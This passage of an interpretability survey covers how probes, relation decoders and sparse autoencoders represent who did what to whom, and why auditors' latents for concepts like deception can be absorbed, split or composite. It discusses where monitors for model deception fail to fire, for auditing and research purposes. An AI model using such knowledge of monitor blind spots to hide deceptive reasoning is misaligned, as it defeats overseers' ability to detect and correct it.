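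Dawlah and colleagues focused mainly on a small part of the activation that a method by Wes Gurnee and colleagues translates into words. A monitor could use this method to list the concepts active in a model, such as "model", "user" and "deceive". Probes limited to this part identified the agent only 57 to 59% of the time, slightly less often than probes limited to a random part of the same size (59 to 64%). These words alone would therefore give a monitor little basis for telling who is deceiving whom.

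This part of the activation may still matter for roles in some models. Removing its ten most active directions at the person's word lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on role questions from 99.0% to 74.0%, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect. Qwen showed no such drop. In Gemma 3 12B, the same removal also hurt answers to simpler questions, so the result is hard to interpret. Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by pushing activations along a fitted direction. This had no effect, but the edits failed a check of whether they were strong enough in all three models, so the null result means little.

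### Finding the right participant in a longer text

A transcript may mention dozens of people and what each of them did. To answer a question about one of them, a model has to retrieve the right pairing from the text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models do this with short lists of people and what they love. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. They distinguish three routes to the answer:

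- **Positional:** the model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink or food from the fourth pair.
- **Lexical:** the model looks for whatever is bound to the name "Tim".
- **Reflexive:** the model has already obtained a pointer to the word "tea" and follows it.

Models need the reflexive route for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. This means the model can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea". It first has to find "tea" and get a pointer back to "Tim".

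To separate the routes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the activation at the end of a second text and inserted it at the end of the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Each route then predicts a different answer to the first text:

| Route | What the inserted activation would carry | Resulting answer |
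|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | nothing relevant | tea |

What looked like a pointer to "pie" might have been the answer "pie" itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentions. The model did not answer "cod", as expected if the activation held a pointer to something missing from the first text. When they made the same replacement one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer, it did answer "cod".

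Earlier studies had mostly used two or three pairs and concluded that models rely on position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position alone doesn't explain the answers in longer lists. With 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, so the model represented position only imprecisely there. The lexical and reflexive routes compensated for this. The lexical route mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive route when it came first. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

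They summarized the mixture in a formula that scores each group i:

score(i) = w₁ · (a bell curve centred on the position) + w₂ · (1 if i is the lexical match) + w₃ · (1 if i is the reflexive match).

The weights w₂ and w₃ depend on where the matching group is, and the bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. For Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between the formula's predicted probabilities and the model's actual ones was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based only on an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than assigning every group the same probability (0.50).

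Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened the lexical route and made the positional information even less precise. After 10,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of one), almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. A model reviewing a long transcript might therefore blame an act on someone mentioned near the real culprit, especially if the act occurred in the middle of the transcript.

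These experiments used one relation at a time. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B texts with several relations. In one, the sentence "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" was followed by a similar one about Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A linear map could read two numbers from the activation at "Berlin", one for the person (second) and one for the relation (second). Plotted against each other, these numbers formed a grid with a cell for each pairing of person and relation. Shifting an activation by one relation on the grid made the model favour the answer from the neighbouring cell, and disturbing activations within the grid's plane lowered accuracy much more than disturbing them in a random plane.

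This grid is like a table without column headings. An auditor could tell from it that something belongs to the second person and the second relation, but would have to look elsewhere to learn whether that relation was "lives in" or "was harmed by". The binding can also have more than one part. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the signals for order and for the entity's identity within attention heads.

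### Linear relation decoders

Other relations come from a model's training instead of the text in front of it, such as the relation between a country and its capital. In 2023 Evan Hernandez and colleagues found that one linear map can often reproduce how a model gets from the subject to the answer:

o ≈ Ws + b.

Here s is the activation for the subject, such as "France", and o is the final activation from which the model produces the answer, "Paris". The matrix W and the offset b are the same for all countries. If every relation had its own map, an auditor might hope to fit one for "harmed" and use it to find whom any given agent harmed.

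Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether such maps are specific to their relations. They applied each map to the subjects of all the other relations, first for 47 relations and then for 79. Many of the maps were interchangeable. A map that gives the country of a capital city also works for dishes, so it seems to extract "country of X" for any X. Maps fitted to the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait each scored around 65% on the other two, which is weaker evidence because there are only two likely answers. Some of the overlap was unrelated to meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "big" and "biggest" start with the same letter.

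Christ and colleagues also compressed the 47 maps from a total of about 788 million numbers to fewer than one million, and still got better accuracy than the original fitting method. They then trained a compressed model to produce maps for relations it had not seen. It succeeded only when the training set included a very similar relation, except in arithmetic, where it reached 96% on new relations such as "number plus X". A rule for producing relation maps is therefore possible in a domain as regular as arithmetic, but they found no general rule for ordinary relations.

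These maps work much better for some relations than for others. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that in OLMo 3 7B, the map from a country to its capital matched the model's own answer 87.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the map from a person to their father. To test whether the difference lies in the relation or in how the model represents the subject, they used prompts like "France is known for", which don't mention the relation, to estimate which words the model associates with each subject. A relation's linear map tended to work better when the answers ranked higher among these words, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models.

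Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a linear map works when the subject is already closely associated with the answer, as France is with Paris. Their evidence is a correlation that fails at both extremes. The map from a first name to a gender works well even though names aren't known for their gender, because there are only two possible answers. The usual scoring also overstates some successes by counting a generic first word as the answer. For the university a person attended, the model's first word was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

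They also split each map into the two terms that it sums, a constant and a term that depends on the subject. For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, the complete map for "capital" gave the right capital for 12. Combining its constant with the subject term from the map for "largest city" also gave 12 capitals, while the constant alone gave none. The constant therefore seems to specify the relation, while the subject term supplies what the model associates with the country. This fits the finding by Christ and colleagues, because a subject term that carries general associations would work for many relations.

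### Reading "A harmed B"

Linear relation decoders are probably the wrong tool for finding out who harmed whom in a particular text. They work for facts that a model strongly associates with a subject, but a model's general associations with "the assistant" don't include which user it misled this morning. A decoder fitted to "harmed" might instead learn a broad property such as "typical victim of X". It would then output "patient" for a surgeon and "tenant" for a landlord, even in a text where the tenant harmed the landlord.

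Probes are more promising, but they have to be applied at the right word. In "The assistant harmed the user", a left-to-right model processes "harmed" before "user", so the activation at the verb can't show who the victim is. The probe has to be applied at a later word. If the model links the participants by tags or pointers, the probe may also have to compare activations at several words. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt built probes of this kind in 2024. Dai and colleagues describe these probes as using the subspace that holds the tags to extract whole propositions.

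The test sentences also have to rule out shortcuts, such as assuming that the first person mentioned performed the act, which works for simple active sentences but fails for passives. Dawlah and colleagues remove this shortcut by crossing roles with word order. Holding back some of the nouns from training shows whether the probe has learned the role or only the pairs it was trained on. For long transcripts, the test should also place the relevant act in the middle of a list of similar acts by other people, where retrieval by position is least reliable.

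As with any probe, the auditor also needs a causal intervention, which here should change only the binding. In a text where Ann harmed Joe and Pete helped Tim, the auditor could shift the signal that links "harmed" to Ann so that it links to Pete, then ask the model who should apologize. If the model still answers "Ann", either the shift was too weak or the answer depends on something else. The auditor could distinguish these cases by first checking whether the same shift changes the model's answer to "Who harmed Joe?"

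## What sparse autoencoders do to combined concepts

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of latents from activations alone, without labels. Researchers then interpret each latent by reading the texts on which it fires. SAE training rewards short descriptions of activations, and the shortest description often uses one latent for a combination of concepts instead of one for each part. An auditor looking for separate "harmful" and "intended" latents may therefore not find them.

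### Training an SAE

For an activation x, an SAE computes a list of strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adds an offset c, and applies a function σ that replaces negative numbers (and in some designs small positive ones) with zero. This gives each latent a strength fᵢ, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by fᵢ and adds the results to a constant b. This sum has the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of features.

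Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the main terms of the training loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) measures how much of the dictionary the SAE uses, often by adding up the strengths, and λ sets the weight of S(f) relative to the reconstruction error. A TopK SAE instead enforces sparsity by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

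The loss does not measure whether the learned features match the ones the model uses. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, training favours the sparser one, even if only the other matches the model's features.

### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose a model stores "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" along four perpendicular directions of length one, and every text describes one coloured shape. The activation for "a red triangle" is then the sum of the directions for "red" and "triangle". Two dictionaries with four latents each can reconstruct every activation perfectly:

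| | Part latents | Composite latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | red, blue, triangle, square | red triangle, red square, blue triangle, blue square |
| Active for "a red triangle" | red at 1, triangle at 1 | red triangle at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |

The composite latent for "red triangle" points along the diagonal between "red" and "triangle", so its activation is about 1.41, the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of 1. Separate latents for "red" and "triangle" would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. The composite is therefore sparser whether we count active latents or add up their activations. As a result, the SAE with the lower loss has no latent for "red", even though the model in this example represents colour and shape separately.

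As the number of colours and shapes grows, composites need more latents than parts do. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes, which need six latents if each colour and shape has its own, or nine if each combination does. With ten of each, the numbers would be 20 and 100. A small dictionary may therefore have room only for the parts, while a large one can hold the combinations.

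Composites also save less when the parts sometimes occur alone. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own. An SAE with a composite latent for two concepts has the same problem unless its dictionary also has room for the separate concepts.

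An SAE may learn a latent for "misled on purpose" only because the two concepts often occur together in its training texts, so the latent doesn't show that the model has a feature for that combination.

A composite latent can fire for a combination that the text does not contain. If the model just adds directions, a red triangle next to a blue square produces the same activation as a red square next to a blue triangle, so the SAE may use the wrong pair of latents. A latent for "harmful and intended" could misfire in the same way.

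### When the general latent does not fire

Other distortions arise when one concept implies another. Every forgery is a deception, so a text about a forged invoice activates both features. Suppose each has a strength of 1 and the directions are perpendicular. An SAE can represent the features separately, or it can include the "deception" direction in its latent for forgery:

| Text | Separate latents | One latent covers both |
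|---|---|---|
| A false excuse | deception at 1 | deception at 1 |
| A forged invoice | deception at 1, forgery at 1 | forgery at 1.41 |

Both columns reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the right-hand one is sparser. But with the right-hand one, an auditor who monitors the "deception" latent would miss the forged invoice, because feature absorption makes the latent fire on the false excuse but not on the forgery. If 25% of texts involve deception, including 5% that involve forgery, absorption lowers the average number of active latents per text from 0.30 to 0.25, and the "deception" latent misses a fifth of all deceptions.

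If specific latents take over every kind of deception, the general latent disappears, which is called feature splitting. Splitting is easier to repair than absorption, which leaves a general latent that looks right on most examples. With splitting, the auditor can see that no general latent exists and monitor the specific ones together.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual sparsity rules favour both outcomes. If the two features have strengths p and q, the sparsity penalty is p + q for separate latents and √(p² + q²) for a single latent, which is always less. In a TopK SAE, using a single latent frees one of the k places for another latent. The proof assumes that reconstruction is equally good either way. Since a latent has a fixed direction, this is exactly true only if the ratio of p to q is constant, so absorption will usually make reconstruction less accurate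 in a real model.

### Absorption in language models

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first showed the effect with four artificial features, one present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the rarer one's latent.

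They then used spelling to look for absorption in real models, because the correct answer is never in doubt. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on Gemma 2 2B to detect words that start with it, and found the SAE latent that best matched the probe. No SAE's latents were as accurate as the probes.

One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it fired on with the share of its firings that were on S-words, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as the first latent usually did.

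Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" direction out of this latent, removing what remained of the latent had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information that the "short" latent had absorbed.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main latent does not fire at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place.

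These experiments concern first letters, so the rates for a concept like deception could differ a lot. But the same cause applies to other concepts, and Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on latents to track deceptive behaviour. An auditor could adapt their method by training a probe for deception and looking at texts where the probe fires but the "deception" latent does not. The latents that are active on those texts may have absorbed the concept.

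### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues showed that larger SAEs capture information that smaller ones miss, as well as splitting and combining what the smaller ones contain. An auditor who used only a small SAE would not see that information. The researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the latent counted it twice.

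Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". Some other latents in larger SAEs each closely matched several latents in a smaller SAE, as we would expect of composites.

Leask and colleagues took such latents apart by training a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four entries to describe each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a latent's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

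The meta-SAE's entries explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the entries listed for "Einstein" don't fully account for it. "Einstein" could still be a feature that the model uses as a unit, and its direction could overlap with "scientist" for the same reason that "bird" overlaps with "animal". The meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, so its entries may be composites themselves.

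An auditor could test a latent for "misled on purpose" more directly by removing the parts of its direction that lie along "misled" and "on purpose", subtracting the remainder from the activation, and checking whether the model's answer changes. A change would suggest that the model represents something about the combination beyond its parts.

### Dictionaries that keep general concepts

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss to prevent absorption. The dictionary consists of nested groups, like Russian dolls, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

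loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. (The activation function limits how many latents can be active.) Suppose the smallest group contains the latent for deception but not the one for forgery. On the forged invoice, the squared error for this group is 2 if the "deception" latent doesn't fire and 1 if it fires at strength 1. Leaving a gap in the general latent therefore has a cost that an ordinary SAE does not have.

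Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. In Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones, but their reconstructions were slightly less accurate.

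Nesting should also discourage some composites, since a small group of latents might have room for 10 colours and 10 shapes but not for their 100 combinations. However, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that latents within a group can still be redundant or composite, and that training runs don't consistently produce the same useful latents. They trained a 65,000-latent SAE seven times, each time carrying over the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, and ended with a core of 197 latents. That number depends partly on the method, because each run started with the previous core's encoder directions fixed.

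Jin and colleagues propose a method that compares latents across a batch of texts. It pairs each latent with the one whose direction is most similar. For each latent in the pair, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across the batch, then adds the two results. Suppose a batch has five deceptive texts, one of which involves forgery. With separate latents, the "deception" latent has strength 1 on all five texts and the "forgery" latent has strength 1 on one, so the sum is √5 + √1, or 3.24. With absorption, the "deception" latent has strength 1 on only four texts and the "forgery" latent has strength √2 on the fifth, so the sum is √4 + √2, or 3.41. The method multiplies this sum by the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions to get the pair's penalty, so unrelated latents are unaffected.

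On Gemma 2 2B, this method reduced splitting and absorption more than any other method with equally accurate reconstructions. Matryoshka SAEs reduced them further, but their reconstructions were less accurate. The proof that the penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs of latents that Jin and colleagues checked. They also report that the method produced the fewest composites, but they measured this by the similarity of the latents' directions, which the method directly penalizes. Low similarity is an imperfect sign of success, since related concepts may have similar directions in the model.

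*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) instead arranges latents in a tree and allows a latent to fire only if its parent does. If "forgery" is a child of "deception", it can't fire while "deception" is off. But a latent may fire only when another does and still not represent a subtype of the other's concept. In one of their SAEs, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like one of its subtypes. Cao and colleagues therefore also train the parent and child to reconstruct the child's concept together.

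In GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, reconstructed activations more accurately, and contained more genuine pairs of general and specific concepts. But many of their latents never fired, and some of their pairs were still unrelated. Trees are also limited in how they handle combined concepts, because each latent has only one parent. "Misled on purpose" belongs under both "misled" and "on purpose". If the SAE puts it under "misled", its latent could still absorb "on purpose".

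### What happens to "shovel" in "yellow shovel"

If latents behaved like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, each with up to five adjectives, in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel." They counted how many of the latents that fired on the noun without adjectives stopped firing on it when adjectives were added.

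Typically, 20 to 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The pattern was broadly the same in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

SAEs do not have to behave this way. Bolik and colleagues tested them on artificial data made by adding known directions. With a large enough dictionary, the latents for a pair of features closely matched the latents for each feature separately. But the features in these data occurred independently, so composites and absorption offered less advantage than they would in real text, where some concepts often occur together.

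When the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers, they found up to about 60% of the lost latents active there, with the highest share for latents lost in the middle layers. Most of these had been active on the noun itself. By the layer where they stopped firing, the encoder's value for about 80% of them was close to zero rather than strongly negative. The model therefore seems to have used this information and then stopped representing it at that position, without actively opposing it. If so, the SAE did not fail, but an auditor who looks at only one layer would miss the information.

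Absorption could explain the rest, since a latent for "yellow shovel" may replace the one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues doubt that it explains most of the loss, because the Matryoshka SAEs in their study, which should have less absorption, showed the same trends as the other types. But they used Matryoshka SAEs only for Gemma 3 and other types only for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, so differences between the models could hide an effect of the SAE type. Also, some of the other SAEs were TopK SAEs, where once k latents are active, a new one can fire only if another switches off. The researchers judged interference between overlapping directions too small to explain the loss.

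Some lost latents may not have represented shovels. The noun comes directly after "a" in "This is a shovel", but after an adjective in "This is a yellow shovel". A latent for nouns that follow an article would therefore stop firing even if the concept had not changed. In an automated test, the lost latents were slightly harder to describe than those that kept firing, which is consistent with this explanation.

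People do not simply add properties when they combine concepts either, as the pet fish example showed, so losing some latents can be correct. But a yellow shovel keeps almost every property of a shovel, so few of the shovel's latents should be lost.

### Typicality again

SAE latents might match human concepts better than raw activations do, since researchers can often say what a latent stands for. Bolik and colleagues tested this by repeating Shani and colleagues' comparison of human typicality ratings with rankings from models. This time, they measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either.

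For most categories, the rank correlation with human ratings was close to zero. The latents recovered some of the boundaries between categories, but their best score was usually below that of the raw activations. The rankings were closer to those from the model's activations than to people's.

This test counts shared latents and ignores how strongly each one fires, even though the properties in a prototype have weights. The result is good evidence that the sets of active latents do not reproduce human typicality, but a measure that used firing strengths might match it better.

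### Do atomic features exist?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that it may exist and that researchers can test for it.

Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K atomic features from a fixed list. They prove that if the texts are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active entries per text. A dictionary with fewer entries in total would need at least twice as many active ones for some texts. The proof requires every combination of K features to occur, so composites are still a danger when the data lack some combinations. In the example of colours and shapes, no text contained red and blue without a shape, and composites needed only half as many active entries.

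A real SAE is smaller than the full list and only approximate. Peng and colleagues prove that under further conditions it should still recover the most common atomic features. This leads to predictions that they tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents:

- **Features should persist in larger dictionaries.** About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE.
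- **SAEs trained on different texts should share features.** Between 26 and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard alternative without sparsity, the figure was at most 15%.
- **General features that split should return in larger dictionaries.** This happened for the latent that best detected words starting with "a".

The table shows how often that latent fired on words with four different beginnings:

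| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues use pets as an example to explain the dip. If an SAE has only one latent for dogs and cats, that latent fires on both, so it works as a "pet" latent. If the SAE has two, the best choice is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat".

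The third latent helps only if the SAE can use "pet" and "dog" together. The largest SAEs could use 128 latents per text, while the smallest could use 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many as the largest, the dip for "a" disappeared. The main cause of splitting may therefore be too strict a limit on active latents, rather than the size of the dictionary. But relaxing the limit has a drawback, because in the spelling experiments by Chanin and colleagues, latents in less sparse SAEs fired on more of the wrong words as well as more of the right ones.

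These results are the best evidence so far that SAEs find something stable. They don't show that the stable latents are atomic, because a composite could persist if its parts nearly always occur together in every dataset. Both models also summarize whole texts, while an auditor usually needs the activations at particular words in a model that writes answers. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next.

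### Going back to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

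Neurons have an advantage over SAE latents for studying combined concepts because neurons are parts of the model, while a composite latent may exist only because it made the SAE's description shorter. If a neuron responds to "misled on purpose" but not to either part alone, the model itself has computed the combination.

Whether a neuron represents one concept depends partly on which descriptions count. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. By that definition, a neuron that fires on tigers and cars represents a single concept, even though English has no word for it. A vague enough description could make almost any neuron look coherent, so an estimate like Cammarata's needs a test of whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new texts.

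A neuron that represents only one concept may be one of many that represent it. An auditor who finds a neuron for deception would still have to check for deceptive texts on which it doesn't fire, just as with a latent.

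## Whether the effects of features add up

The effects of two features may not add up even when their activations do, because the later layers are nonlinear. In the warning example from the opening section, an auditor who measured the effects of "misled" and "on purpose" separately and added them would have predicted no warning, but the two together triggered one.

### Measuring additivity

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well such predictions work. For each text, they follow these steps:

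1. Choose a layer and a word position, and find the 16 SAE latents that are most active there.
2. Keep what some of the 16 latents contribute to the activation and subtract what the others contribute. The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 gives the original activation.
3. Run the remaining layers and record one number, such as how much higher the model scores "are" than "is".
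4. Repeat this for 384 random subsets of the latents, out of 65,536 possible ones.
5. Fit a formula to 256 of the results and test it on the other 128.

The simplest formula is a constant plus one fixed effect for each latent in the subset. A second formula also has a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents, and adds that term only when both latents are in the subset.

The additivity residual is the share of the output's variance that the best sum of single effects leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add exactly and 1 if the single effects explain none of it.

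Suppose there are only two latents, A and B. The output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The interaction is the actual output with both minus the output expected from adding the single effects, 3 − (1 + 1) = 1.

To find the residual, give the four subsets equal weight. Each latent adds 1 to the output when the other is absent and 2 when it is present, so its best single effect is the average, 1.5. The best constant is then −0.25:

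| Latents kept | Output | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the outputs is 19/16, so the residual is 1/19, or about 5%.

Even when the residual is only 5%, an auditor who tested each latent alone would predict an output of 2 for both together, when the actual output is 3. The same interaction of 1 gives a residual of 1/3 in the warning example, because its outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1 vary less overall. For XOR, with outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0, the residual is 1.

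### Single effects explain most of the output

Ma and colleagues measured the residual in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The median residual across texts was above zero in all 57. As a check, they replaced the remaining layers with a linear readout, for which effects must add, and the residual fell to zero apart from rounding error.

In their main comparison, which used layers about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through three models, most residuals were small:

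| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Naming who received something | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing two numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Factual recall had larger residuals than copying or agreement in all three models. Part of this difference may come from how the output was measured. For factual recall, the output was the score of the right answer, while for copying and agreement it was the difference between two scores, which cancels any effect common to both.

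Effects added up less well in earlier layers. For factual recall in Mistral, the residual was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.055 at layer 24. Residuals fell between the earliest and latest layers in eight of nine comparisons, at least partly because fewer nonlinear layers remain after a late layer. The exception was copying in Llama, where the residual rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

An SAE is only one way of dividing an activation into pieces. To test whether the division matters, Ma and colleagues randomly mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new pieces with the same total. The latents had a lower median residual than the mixed pieces in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixed pieces. For number comparison in the same model, the medians were almost equal (0.065 and 0.066, from a smaller sample of texts than in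 the table).

Some of this advantage may come from the latents' unequal sizes. If one latent outweighs the other 15, the output has roughly two values, with and without that latent, and a constant plus one effect can fit any two values. Mixing spreads the large latent over many pieces. Composite latents could also contribute to the advantage. If an SAE has a single latent for "misled on purpose", any interaction between "misled" and "on purpose" counts as that latent's own effect. The effects of latents may therefore add up even when the concepts interact.

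### What pairs of latents add

Adding pairs to the formula improved its predictions in all 18 cases. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. A formula with 120 random triples instead of the pairs did worse, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more terms. For copying, factual recall and naming the recipient, pairs accounted for 34 to 69% of the residual in the earliest layers that Ma and colleagues tested and 71 to 86% in the latest. The rest comes from interactions among three or more latents and from fitting errors.

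Fitting the pairs takes many runs of the model. With 160 subsets per text, adding pairs improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 cases. With 224, it improved the ranking in all 18. Ma and colleagues also fit a new formula for each text, so their results don't show whether two latents interact the same way in different texts. An auditor who wants a general rule for combining "harmful" and "intended" would need to know whether they do.

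The choice of latents and behaviours also limits how far the results apply to an audit. The 16 strongest latents in a text aren't necessarily the ones an auditor cares about, and the selection would leave out a weakly active latent for consent. None of the six behaviours involves negation or a value-relevant concept such as harm. Only one, naming the recipient, involves roles, and a model can do that by picking the name that occurs once.

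The test is harsher than an audit in one respect, because it removes eight of the 16 latents on average, while an auditor might remove only one or two. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each selected latent's contribution, the effects came closer to adding up in eight of nine cases.

### Backup components

Effects can also fail to add up because one component takes over when another is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should favour "Mary". Three attention heads normally raise the score of the right name, which leads the other name by 2.57 points. Removing all three heads lowers this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their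 individual effects.

A backup may have no effect until the main component is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each component in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

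If latents have backups too, an auditor could remove a latent for consent, see no change in the verdict, and wrongly conclude that the model ignores consent. Removing other latents while the first is missing would help rule this out.

Removing two components together can also have less effect than the sum of removing each alone. If a later unit needs both inputs, removing either one already switches it off. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested 20 pairs of SAE latents from the same biological pathways in a network trained on biological data. Removing both latents typically had 74% of the summed effect.

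### Steering with several directions at once

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it produces an answer. Steering with several directions at once is a direct test of whether their effects combine, and the results are much less regular than those from removing latents.

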